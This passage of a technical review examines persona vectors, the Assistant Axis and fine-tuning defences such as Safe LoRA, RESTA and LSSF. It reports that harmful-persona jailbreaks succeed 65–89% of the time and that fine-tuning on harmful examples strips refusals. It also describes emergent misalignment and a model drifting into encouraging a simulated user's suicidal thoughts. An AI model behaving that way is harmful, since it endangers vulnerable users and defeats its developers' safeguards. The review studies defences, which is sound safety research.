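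The measure gives another reason not to use the size of τ to judge what a model learned. Storing one bit for every weight of SmolLM3 takes about 3 billion bits. The full GSM8K training set takes about 30 million bits, so even a heavily compressed weight difference can be a hundred times larger than the data that produced it.

### Character traits across training

If post-training selects a character, the base model should already represent the traits that make it up. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested when these representations appear. A persona vector is an activation direction that raises or lowers a trait. The researchers computed each one as the difference in mean activations between text a model wrote when prompted to show the trait and text it wrote when prompted to show the opposite.

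Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a fictional person called Alex in the prompts and asked what Alex would do. The traits were evil, sycophantic (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impolite and humorous. The researchers extracted vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and added each one to the activations of other checkpoints. A judge model scored the resulting text from 0 to 100 for each trait.

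Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the humour vector developed much more slowly than the evil vector. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model towards the trait. The effects were often modest. In one comparison of prompt styles, adding an evil vector raised the average score from 1.6 to about 14.

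Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the same base-model vectors after each stage of post-training. SFT reduced the effect only for impoliteness. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly after DPO, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. The researchers conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses traits that pretraining created.

The effect of the evil vector rose after SFT. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain the rise here, because the vectors came from the base model. SFT may have made the model easier to push towards evil, or the rise may come from the prompt format, since the post-trained models answered in their chat format and the base model did not.

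These results look different from the safety scores for Olmo 3.1 32B, which were highest after SFT and fell slightly after DPO. The models differ in size, but resisting an evil persona and refusing harmful requests may well be separate effects of training. One effect may also be much easier to detect in the weights than the other. If Olmo 3 resembles OLMo 2, where DPO changed the weights far less than SFT did, the part of τ that makes these traits harder to evoke is very small.

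The main findings held for a second model, Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came after 1.4% of pretraining. Post-training weakened most of its vectors less than it weakened Olmo 3's. The exception was evil. Vectors for that trait from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model.

### Where the default assistant lies

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most.

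In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the default assistant was within 0.03 of the professional end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. To find out whether it predates post-training, Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's base model on the text that the chat model had written in each role. The main direction was almost the same in both models (cosine similarity 0.93). This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not that it would write as any of them on its own.

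In a second test, the researchers added the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them continue openings such as "My job is to". Moving towards the assistant end made the models describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. So in base models, the axis mostly represents helpful humans. Lu and colleagues infer that post-training attaches other features to it, including being an AI.

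A model's position on this axis also affects safety. Jailbreaks that told the chat models to adopt a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same harmful questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant lowered the success rate, usually because they gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

Lu and colleagues also tried a milder intervention, activation capping, on Qwen and Llama. It leaves an activation h alone unless its component along the axis v falls below a minimum m:

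h ← h + v × max(m − h·v, 0)

This capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four capability tests. Some conversations moved the models away from the assistant persona without any jailbreak, especially those about emotional problems or the model's own consciousness. In one, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented this.

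Persona still accounts for only part of safety. When Qwen played a role and then received a harmful request, its position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### One trained vector per layer

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct test of selection. Its author froze every weight of Qwen3-4B-Base and trained one vector for each of the 36 layers:

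h_l ← h_l + v_l

The model adds the same vector v_l at layer l for every token, whatever the user asks. Training adjusted these vectors so that the model would predict conversations from the Tülu 3 SFT data. One vector per layer takes about 92,000 numbers. A version with three vectors per layer worked better and takes 276,000, which is about 0.007% of the number of weights in the model.

The author made 11 training runs with different settings and datasets of 100 to 20,000 conversations. Two runs produced gibberish. In the best of the others, the base model followed instructions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and came close to the official chat model's score on a small test of 25 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and whether the model ended its turns properly.

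The main weakness was in ending turns. With the vectors at 1.5 times their normal strength, one of the better runs managed six to eight exchanges before the model began writing the user's messages as well. This happened sooner when the requests were repetitive, such as a series of sums. The runs with more data, 20,000 conversations, were worse at ending turns. Training on the user's messages as well as the assistant's may have contributed to the problem. At about three times their normal strength, the vectors tended to make the model write in Spanish.

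The title overstates the result, since fitting vectors to SFT conversations is itself a form of post-training. A constant vector acts as a bias term in the layer, so the experiment in effect produced a tiny weight difference. It does show that a change that can't depend on the request is enough to start an assistant's behaviour, so the base model has to supply everything specific to the answer. Qwen's pretraining data may include many chatbot conversations, which would make this easier. The experiment did not test safety.

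### Poorer predictions of people

Selecting an assistant persona makes other kinds of text less likely, including some that describe people accurately. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They gave each model the transcript so far and measured the probability it assigned to what the participant did next.

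Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models also trained on images. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. But the gap has widened with newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

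Chat models are also less random, as the experiments that scaled τ showed, while people's choices are noisy. This can be only part of the explanation. If post-training only made a model more certain of its first choice, that choice would match people's responses as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it did not. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Base models may reproduce human errors that post-training corrects.

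Persona prompts that gave a model the participant's age, nationality and other details did almost nothing to make up for the loss, but fine-tuning on human responses helped. Centaur, a model trained on some of these experiments, predicted people better even in experiments left out of its training (d = 0.28). The loss therefore comes from what developers train the model to do, and further training can reverse it.

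### Weaker recall of facts

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compared how well base and chat models recall facts without looking them up, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. Gemma 3 27B's base model scored 0.684 out of 1 when completing sentences, while its chat version scored 0.568 through the chat interface.

That gap of 0.116 combines the effects of the weights, the prompt and the method of choosing among sampled answers. When Khalil and Mourad used the same completion system for both versions, the gap was 0.085. It was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. Weaker recall therefore results from some post-training recipes but not others.

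The Gemma 3 27B base model answered 95% of 100 questions about area correctly at least once in 8 to 12 attempts, compared with 69% for the chat model. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the chat model forgot facts. Less varied answers could explain some of this drop, because a model that repeats itself has fewer chances to be right. But they can't easily explain why the chat model's most frequent answer was correct for only 58% of questions, compared with 88% for the base model.

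This doesn't contradict the finding that post-training preserves how models represent simple facts. Du and colleagues asked models to label statements as true or false, which is easier than producing a number to within 5%. The chat model may still hold some of the missing facts in a form that neither prompt brings out.

### How much selection explains

The case for selection is strong for ordinary questions and direct harmful requests. A prompt, a new output layer and a set of constant vectors each reproduced much of a chat model's behaviour while leaving most or all of the base weights unchanged. The persona experiments suggest that this is possible because the base models already represented the relevant characters and traits. Much of τ's visible effect is probably to make one of these characters the default.

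But the experiments show what a base model can do with help, and τ may produce the same behaviour differently. Selecting an assistant persona also doesn't determine what kind of assistant it will be. LIMA fine-tuning selected one that complied with harmful requests, so a method could preserve the assistant persona in τ and still lose the refusals.

Selection also doesn't explain how firmly the model keeps to its role. Persona jailbreaks often worked even on fully post-trained models, and Lin and colleagues did not test URIAL against them. A prompted base model may match a chat model on plain requests but be much easier to manipulate. Training against many attacks could add protection that no short prompt provides, and tests of tone or format would not detect this part of τ.

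Long tasks are even harder to account for. The vectors on Qwen failed within a few exchanges, and the task-complexity tests used single questions with short answers. An agent has to use tools, notice errors and keep to a goal over many steps. Recipes such as Rufus-Air train these skills extensively, and nobody in these studies tried to reproduce them with a prompt or a few vectors.

The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning selects reasoning ability already in the base model or adds new ability. The opening that improved the Olmo 3 base model's maths suggests selection, but it had no counterpart in Llama 3.1. SmolLM3's higher maximum after post-training suggests that some of its mathematical ability was new, or at least that no method tried on the base model could elicit it. SmolLM3's post-training combined several stages, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came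 from reinforcement learning.

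## Fine-tuning defences that project onto the difference

Safe LoRA treats the whole of τ as a safety direction, and Hsu and colleagues report that it restores almost all the safety that fine-tuning removes. This is surprising if τ mixes refusals with persona, format and general skills. The likely explanation is that Safe LoRA's formula nearly cancels the fine-tuning in every layer it changes, which returns those layers close to the chat model's weights.

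### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA starts after someone has fine-tuned a chat model with LoRA. For each weight matrix with a LoRA update Δ, Hsu and colleagues build a projector from the chat-minus-base difference V:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The method then computes the cosine similarity between Δ and its projection ĈΔ. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces Δ with ĈΔ. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged. The idea is that an update pointing away from V is more likely to have damaged safety. The method needs only the two public checkpoints, with no data or further training.

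Calculating the inverse takes about two seconds per matrix, so they normally use a version that is 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

The main experiments use LoRA of rank 8 on two attention matrices per block, the query and value matrices. Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks, which makes 64 matrices. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 (safe) to 5. Usefulness is either a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, or the word overlap between the model's summaries of dialogues and reference summaries:

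| Model and fine-tuning data | Harmfulness: chat model | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Usefulness: chat model | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 1.06 | 4.66 | 1.06 | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.10 | 4.64 | 1.10 | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca instructions | 1.06 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries and harmful examples | 1.06 | 2.63 | 1.30 | 34.0% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
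| Llama 3 8B, summaries and harmful examples | 1.10 | 1.65 | 1.27 | 28.7% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma, summaries and harmful examples | 1.03 | 3.80 | 2.21 | 32.4% | 50.0% | 46.5% |

In the first two rows, Safe LoRA projected every LoRA layer, and each model scored almost the same as its original chat model. Llama 3 also lost the MT-Bench gain from fine-tuning. Deleting the LoRA update would have produced about the same result.

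The summary experiments are harder to dismiss, because the models kept nearly all of their new skill. Safe LoRA projected only 7 of the 64 matrices in Llama 2 (11%) and about 35% in Llama 3. Hsu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 needs more projection because its alignment is weaker. In another test on Llama 2, half of the training examples were harmful and Safe LoRA projected 34 matrices. The summary score was still 49.7%, so much of the LoRA update was evidently unnecessary for summarising.

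Small differences between these scores mean little. Llama 2 fine-tuned with 10% harmful examples has a harmfulness score of 2.63 in the main experiment and 1.53 in the further test, although the settings were meant to be the same.

### The exact projector should change nothing

The algebra here and in the next two subsections is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's definitions. Suppose V is square and has full rank, so that it has an inverse. Then (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and

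Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. The columns of V span the whole output space, so every possible update already lies in the supposed safety subspace. Projecting changes nothing, the cosine similarity is always 1, and no layer ever falls below the threshold.

The query and value matrices in Llama 2 7B are square (4096 × 4096). In Llama 3 8B, the value matrices have fewer outputs than inputs, so VᵀV has no inverse, but using the pseudoinverse instead gives the identity again. The exact projector removes something only if V has more outputs than inputs, as in some MLP matrices, or lacks full rank.

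Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version works. On the 100 harmful examples, it brought Llama 2's harmfulness down to 1.18, where an identity matrix would have left it at 4.66. MT-Bench came to 5.96, between the fine-tuned model's 4.54 and the chat model's 6.31. There are three possible reasons:

- **Rank.** V would lack full rank if Meta had trained the chat model with low-rank updates, but Llama 2's post-training was not limited in that way. Rounding in the stored weights also adds noise that makes an exact loss of rank unlikely.
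- **Precision.** VᵀV squares the singular values, so a ratio of 10,000 between the largest and smallest becomes 100 million, which is more than single-precision arithmetic can handle reliably. The computed inverse could then be badly wrong. A routine that treats small singular values as zero would instead produce a real projection onto the stronger directions.
- **Code.** The program may have calculated something other than the printed formula.

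The published numbers can't decide between these. Rerunning the calculation and checking whether Ĉ equals the identity would settle it quickly.

### The fast version is mostly shrinkage

The fast version C is not a projector. A projector leaves some directions unchanged and removes the others, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its own main directions) are all 1 or 0. If V has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the eigenvalues of C are

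σᵢ² / ‖V‖.

These add up to ‖V‖. For an n × n matrix, their average is ‖V‖/n, which is also the root-mean-square entry of V. The amount of an update that C keeps therefore depends on the size of V's entries.

The toy matrix from the beginning, with singular values 3 and 1, shows the difference:

```
   V          exact projector          C
[2   1]           [1   0]         [1.58   1.26]
[1   2]           [0   1]         [1.26   1.58]
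```

Here C has eigenvalues of 2.85 and 0.32, so it nearly triples changes in one direction and cuts changes in the other by two-thirds. If we divide V by 1,000, the exact projector is still the identity, but the eigenvalues of C fall to 0.00285 and 0.00032, so C removes more than 99.7% of any change.

Real weight differences are more like the second case. If the typical entry of V is 0.001, in line with the values Tan and colleagues found for Llama 2, the average eigenvalue of C is also 0.001, and a typical update shrinks almost to zero.

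C shrinks some directions less than the average. Its largest eigenvalue is ‖V‖ divided by the stable rank of V. With n = 4,096 and entries around 0.001, ‖V‖ is about 4.1. At a stable rank of 157, the average for OLMo 2 7B, an update along even the strongest direction keeps only 2.6% of its size. At a stable rank of 20, as in one Mistral model, it keeps about 20%. These are estimates, since Hsu and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues for Llama 2, but V would have to be unusually large or concentrated for C to preserve much of an update.

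In a projected layer, then, the final weights are

W_chat + CΔ ≈ W_chat.

This explains why projecting every layer reproduced the chat model's scores. It also fits the result for full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, where Safe LoRA reduced the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 95.5% to 3.03%, the same share as the original chat model.

### What the threshold measures

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the layer test can't detect that C has almost erased an update. In the toy case, an update with equal parts in both directions has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to its "projection", whether or not we divide V by 1,000.

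The test may not depend much on the update either. For a random update to a large matrix, the cosine similarity is approximately

√(D/n), where D = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

D is roughly the number of directions over which V is spread. If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, D is m. With the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used for Llama 2, a random update would fail in any 4096 × 4096 layer where V is spread over fewer than about 500 directions. Fine-tuning updates are not random, so their content can matter too. But some layers may look unsafe only because post-training concentrated its change in fewer directions there.

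A second measure in the paper has a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues justify projecting every layer after harmful training on the grounds that the distance between Δ and CΔ was much larger than after training on Alpaca. If C is close to zero, that distance is about the size of Δ, so the larger distance shows that the harmful training changed the weights more, but not that it changed them in an unsafe direction.

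### Deleting the update instead of projecting it

If shrinkage explains the protection, deleting the update from the selected layers should work about as well. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, made nearly this comparison. They used V to choose ten LoRA layers, then either replaced each update with its projection or removed it entirely. The training data were 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase:

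| Model | Attacks succeeding: LoRA | Projected | Deleted | Summary score: LoRA | Projected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 31.0 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 35.4 | 36.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 70.5% | 29.7% | 25.6% | 32.6 | 33.3 | 34.3 |

Deletion leaves nothing of V in the weights, but it protected the models as well as projection did, with no greater loss of skill. Both methods used V to choose the layers, so these results don't show whether ten randomly chosen layers would have done as well.

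Ao and colleagues also give the formula for the exact projector, so it is again unclear what they calculated. They used LoRA on all four attention matrices, which are square in Llama 2, so exact projection should have left the updates unchanged. If they used something like C instead, projecting an update was almost the same as deleting it, and their distance measure mostly selected the layers with the largest updates.

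In one of their results, the attack success rate on Llama 2 rose from 6.9% after deleting the updates to 10 layers to 8.6% after deleting the updates to 20. This doesn't fit simple shrinkage, because deleting more updates should bring the model closer to the chat model, on which 5.2% of attacks succeed. The difference is small and could be chance, or the remaining updates may work badly without the ones they were trained alongside.

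*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) helps explain why a partial return to the chat weights can be enough. It describes a "safety basin" around each aligned model, a region of weight space in which the model stays about equally safe. Just outside the basin, safety disappears almost at once. A defence therefore only has to bring the fine-tuned model back inside, and shrinking the update can do this even if we don't know which directions encode safety. New skills could survive the shrinking if they don't change as abruptly with the weights.

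Three controls would show whether V contributes anything to Safe LoRA:

- a random matrix of the same size ‖V‖ in place of V, applied to the same layers. Its C would have the same average eigenvalue.
- plain shrinkage, which multiplies the update in those layers by one small number.
- CΔ scaled back up to the length of Δ. If V holds the safe directions, the model should still be safe after this.

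Hsu and colleagues report none of them. Ponkshe and colleagues came closest to the third. They used a true projector onto the strongest half of V's directions, and harmful updates kept about half their effect.

### A reference model trained to be harmful

To test a different V, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on a few harmful samples until it lost its guardrails, then subtracted the resulting weights from the chat weights instead of the base model's weights. The harmfulness scores across 11 categories were extremely close to those with the ordinary V. They conclude that the public base model is good enough and that users don't need to train an unsafe model of their own.

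The base model lacks nearly everything that makes a chat model an assistant, while the harmfully tuned model lost mainly its refusals. The result could mean that the two differences contain the same safety directions despite differing so much otherwise.

A true projection onto the second difference should also have failed, because projection ignores sign. The LoRA update under test also came from purely harmful examples, and if it changed the weights in similar directions, the projection would have kept those changes. The shrinkage explanation avoids this problem, because a few harmful samples probably produce a small V, which makes C close to zero. Reporting the size of CΔ for both references would show whether this happened.

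### Penalising updates outside the difference

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, apply the same idea during training. They add a penalty to the loss for the part of the update that lies outside the alignment direction:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − Ĉ)Δ‖²

The formula for Ĉ is again the exact projector. If V is square and full-rank, I − Ĉ is zero and the penalty has no effect. Treating V as one long vector instead would make Ĉ a true projection onto a single direction. Almost all of any update would then lie outside that direction, so the penalty would be approximately λ‖Δ‖², which pulls the weights back towards the chat model whichever way they moved. Using C in place of Ĉ would have nearly the same effect.

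With the method, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe replies 4.1% of the time on average across five training mixtures with up to 20% harmful examples, compared with 6.8% for Safe LoRA and 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its task accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 81.0% for Safe LoRA and 83.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The six baselines don't include a plain penalty on the size of the update, which would be the natural control. On the mixture with no harmful examples, Safe LoRA had the same scores as ordinary fine-tuning, probably because no layer fell below Safe LoRA's threshold.

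Yang and colleagues support their choice of direction with two observations. The first is that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to V, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They take this as a sign that V encodes safety. However, if V were mainly a safety direction, harmful training should partly reverse it, making the cosine similarity clearly negative. The random baseline is also oddly high. Two random 4096 × 4096 matrices typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0002 in magnitude, so the harmful updates are, if anything, more aligned with V than random matrices would be.

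The second observation is that the chat model stays safe when its weights move along V but quickly becomes unsafe when they move in the harmful direction. Yang and colleagues call this a "narrow safety basin" and infer that movement at right angles to V is dangerous. But random directions are also almost at right angles to V, and in the original safety basin experiments a model could move some distance along them and stay safe. The harmful direction is dangerous because harmful training produced it, and its angle to V explains little more.

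### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use V only to choose layers. They first train a second LoRA update, Δ_safe, on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. Wherever the cosine similarity between Δ and CΔ falls below a threshold, they mix the two updates:

Δ_new = αΔ + (1 − α)Δ_safe

With α = 0.8, the setting for Llama 2, each selected layer keeps 80% of its fine-tuning. This is much milder than Safe LoRA, which nearly erases it. The best thresholds selected 28 layers in Llama 2 and 34 in the two Qwen models.

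The comparison includes a merge of the whole fine-tuned model with the original chat model. If the weights given to the two models add up to one, this is plain shrinkage of every layer by the same factor, without V. Each cell gives the share of harmful replies on the DirectHarm test, then accuracy on GSM8K, the fine-tuning task:

| Model | Chat model | LoRA | Merge with chat model | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
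|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% / 22.7% | 27.8% / 27.4% | 9.5% / 25.9% | 10.2% / 26.2% | 7.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% / 73.8% | 28.3% / 78.2% | 13.5% / 77.1% | 15.1% / 77.9% | 8.8% / 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% / 58.4% | 25.3% / 70.1% | 17.4% / 69.3% | 22.3% / 74.4% | 8.2% / 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% / 54.6% | 22.1% / 77.0% | 17.7% / 65.7% | 19.4% / 78.1% | 10.1% / 78.4% |

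The plain merge was safer than Safe LoRA in all four models, and again when Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned all four on medical questions. The merge also lost more of the new skill every time. The two methods shrink the update by different amounts, so these results can't show that V is useless. Safe LoRA may have an advantage in choosing layers, or it may just have changed fewer of them.

SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than their original chat versions. Moving the weights back towards the chat model would probably not do that, so the extra safety most likely comes from Δ_safe and the data used to produce it.

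Djuhera and colleagues also tested how much the choice of V matters. For Qwen2, they built the safety subspace once with the base model and once with a model tuned on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections stayed the same. They suggest that the choice mainly affects where to set the threshold. They don't specify which weights they subtracted from the safety-tuned model's. If they subtracted the base model's, the two versions of V would be nearly identical, because brief safety tuning changes the weights far less than post-training does. If they subtracted the chat model's, two quite different versions of V selected mostly the same layers, which would suggest that the selection depends little on what V encodes.

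There is also no settled way to measure deviation. Ao and colleagues got better results with a distance than with cosine similarity, while Djuhera and colleagues found the reverse. When they selected layers by distance, their merged Llama 3.1 scored only 42.1% on GSM8K, far below both the chat model and the fine-tuned one, so something other than the choice of layers may have gone wrong in that merge.

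### CSULoRA

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same V but avoids both problems with the formula. It keeps only the strongest singular directions of V, enough to hold 95% of its squared Frobenius norm, and builds true projectors from them on the output side (P_L) and the input side (P_R). These split an update into four parts: one inside both subspaces, one inside only the output subspace, one inside only the input subspace, and one outside both.

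The first part stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref),

where E is the squared size of that part. E_ref is the squared size of the first part plus 5% of the squared size of the whole update. A part that is large compared with the first therefore shrinks the most. Finally, the method finds the closest matrix of the original LoRA rank.

This can still shrink the update considerably. Suppose the subspaces cover a fifth of the output directions and a fifth of the input directions, and the update is random. The first part then holds 4% of the update's squared length, the two mixed parts 16% each, and the last part 64%. The formula multiplies the mixed parts by 0.36 and the last part by 0.12, which leaves an update about 30% as long as the original. Wider subspaces would shrink it less.

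Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, then the average IFEval score for instruction following:

| Model | Chat model | LoRA | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7% / 73.6% | 60.6% / 83.0% | 62.1% / 80.9% | 1.7% / 79.2% |
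| Gemma 3 4B | 2.5% / 76.5% | 48.9% / 84.4% | 4.0% / 85.1% | 1.4% / 85.8% |

The Llama model became as safe as the chat model and kept 60% of its gain in instruction following. The Gemma model kept all of its gain. Scaling down the LoRA update by a constant might have the same effect if harmful behaviour needs a larger change than instruction following does. The baselines did not include this, although it only requires changing one number.

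Safe LoRA failed completely on the Llama model at a threshold of 0.5. The threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used selected so few layers that it had almost no effect. Deleting ten layers by Ao and colleagues' method also failed here, with 52.3% of harmful requests succeeding on Llama and 50.2% on Gemma. Shrinking a few layers is therefore not always enough. Safe LoRA did much better than deletion on Gemma, which could be evidence for V, but the two methods chose layers by different rules and may have changed different numbers of them.

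Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their subspace a proxy and accept that it may be entangled with directions unrelated to safety. They cite an earlier version of Ponkshe and colleagues' work as a reason for this doubt.

### Harm that spreads from narrow training

All of these tests measure whether a model answers harmful requests. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) instead tested Safe LoRA on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

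Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They applied Safe LoRA at several thresholds, with V as the usual difference between chat and base weights. It did not prevent the misalignment from spreading beyond the training tasks, although the models learned those tasks well and stayed coherent. We would expect this result if enough of the update survived the projection to teach both the task and the wider misalignment. A projection that kept updates within safe directions should have let the models learn the task without the wider misalignment.

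Penalising the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original chat model's was much more effective. This directly keeps the model's behaviour close to the chat model's, so it doesn't need the weight difference. But Kaczér and colleagues found that it also made some harmless tasks harder to learn, such as arithmetic with the meanings of the plus and times signs swapped.

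## Safety vectors built from closer pairs of models

Because τ mixes refusals with format, persona and skills, some researchers have tried to build a cleaner safety vector by subtracting two models that differ in safety and as little else as possible. If the effects of training simply added up, everything else would cancel:

```
  safe model     =  shared weights + format + persona + safety
− unsafe model   =  shared weights + format + persona
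  safety vector  =                                      safety
```

Any other difference between the two models stays in the result, so the quality of the vector depends on how well the pair matches.

### Subtracting a copy that no longer refuses

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, avoid the base-to-chat difference because it encodes helpfulness as well as safety. Their method, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), replaces the base model with a copy of the chat model that has had brief further training to comply with harmful requests. This copy still follows instructions and answers as an assistant, so those abilities should largely cancel:

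δ = θ_chat − θ_compliant

To repair a fine-tuned model, RESTA adds half of this vector:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + 0.5δ

Safe LoRA removes nearly all of the fine-tuning in the layers it changes, while RESTA keeps all of it. RESTA also uses the sign of the safety change, which doesn't affect projection.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B's chat model separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and maths. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on four sets of harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4:

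| Harmful questions | Chat model | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | All weights fine-tuned | All weights + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The compliant copy was trained on some CatQA questions, so the other three sets are fairer tests. Task scores fell by about 2.4% on average for the LoRA models and 0.5% for the fully fine-tuned ones. The LoRA maths model's GSM8K score stayed at 26.4, and the LoRA code model solved two fewer of 164 programming problems.

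The vector came from English data and worked less well in other languages. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, RESTA reduced the LoRA models' rate of harmful answers from 55.1% to 37.8%. This is further evidence that Llama 2's safety training is partly tied to English.

Style could have affected these results too. The compliant copy was trained on answers written by an Alpaca-tuned version of Llama 2, so δ points away from Alpaca's style as well as from compliance. Three of the five fine-tuned models were also trained on versions of Alpaca, and adding δ may have partly undone that training. This can't be the main explanation, though, because harmful answers also fell from 31.1% to 10.5% in the LoRA maths model, which wasn't trained on Alpaca.

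The tests didn't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse everything.

### Filtering the safety vector

Even a vector from a close pair can do a lot of damage. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, trained Llama 3.1 8B's chat model further on a jailbreak dataset to make it safer, then examined the weight change. Adding the whole change back to the chat model just gives the safer model, which had lost much of its ability to follow instructions and reason:

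| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies to harmful requests | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 87% | 81.7 | 68.3 |
| With the whole safety vector | 98% | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| With the filtered safety vector | 98% | 81.9 | 68.5 |

Over-refusal may explain some of the loss, as it did when Mou and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on refusals. But a vector from LoRA training also hurt performance, lowering the IFEval score to 45.8, so restricting safety training to a LoRA update evidently doesn't always protect other skills.

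The filter, called low-rank safety subspace fusion (LSSF), keeps only part of the vector. For each weight matrix, it records the outputs when the safe model processes 128 harmful requests and its refusals. It then finds the main directions of those outputs, U, and adds only the part of the safety vector that writes to them:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α UUᵀδ

Zhou and colleagues choose the number of directions separately for each matrix and give the strongest directions extra weight.

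They also compared LSSF with RESTA on models fine-tuned for new tasks with some harmful examples in the data. Both methods used the difference between a chat model and a compliant copy. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the task score (accuracy for classification, BLEU word overlap for medical answers):

| Task and model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, Llama 3.1 8B | 4% / 86 | 51% / 69 | 100% / 85 |
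| News topics, Qwen2.5 7B | 9% / 91 | 99% / 92 | 100% / 92 |
| Question topics, Llama 3.1 8B | 4% / 63 | 33% / 25 | 100% / 64 |
| Question topics, Qwen2.5 7B | 20% / 68 | 94% / 63 | 100% / 68 |
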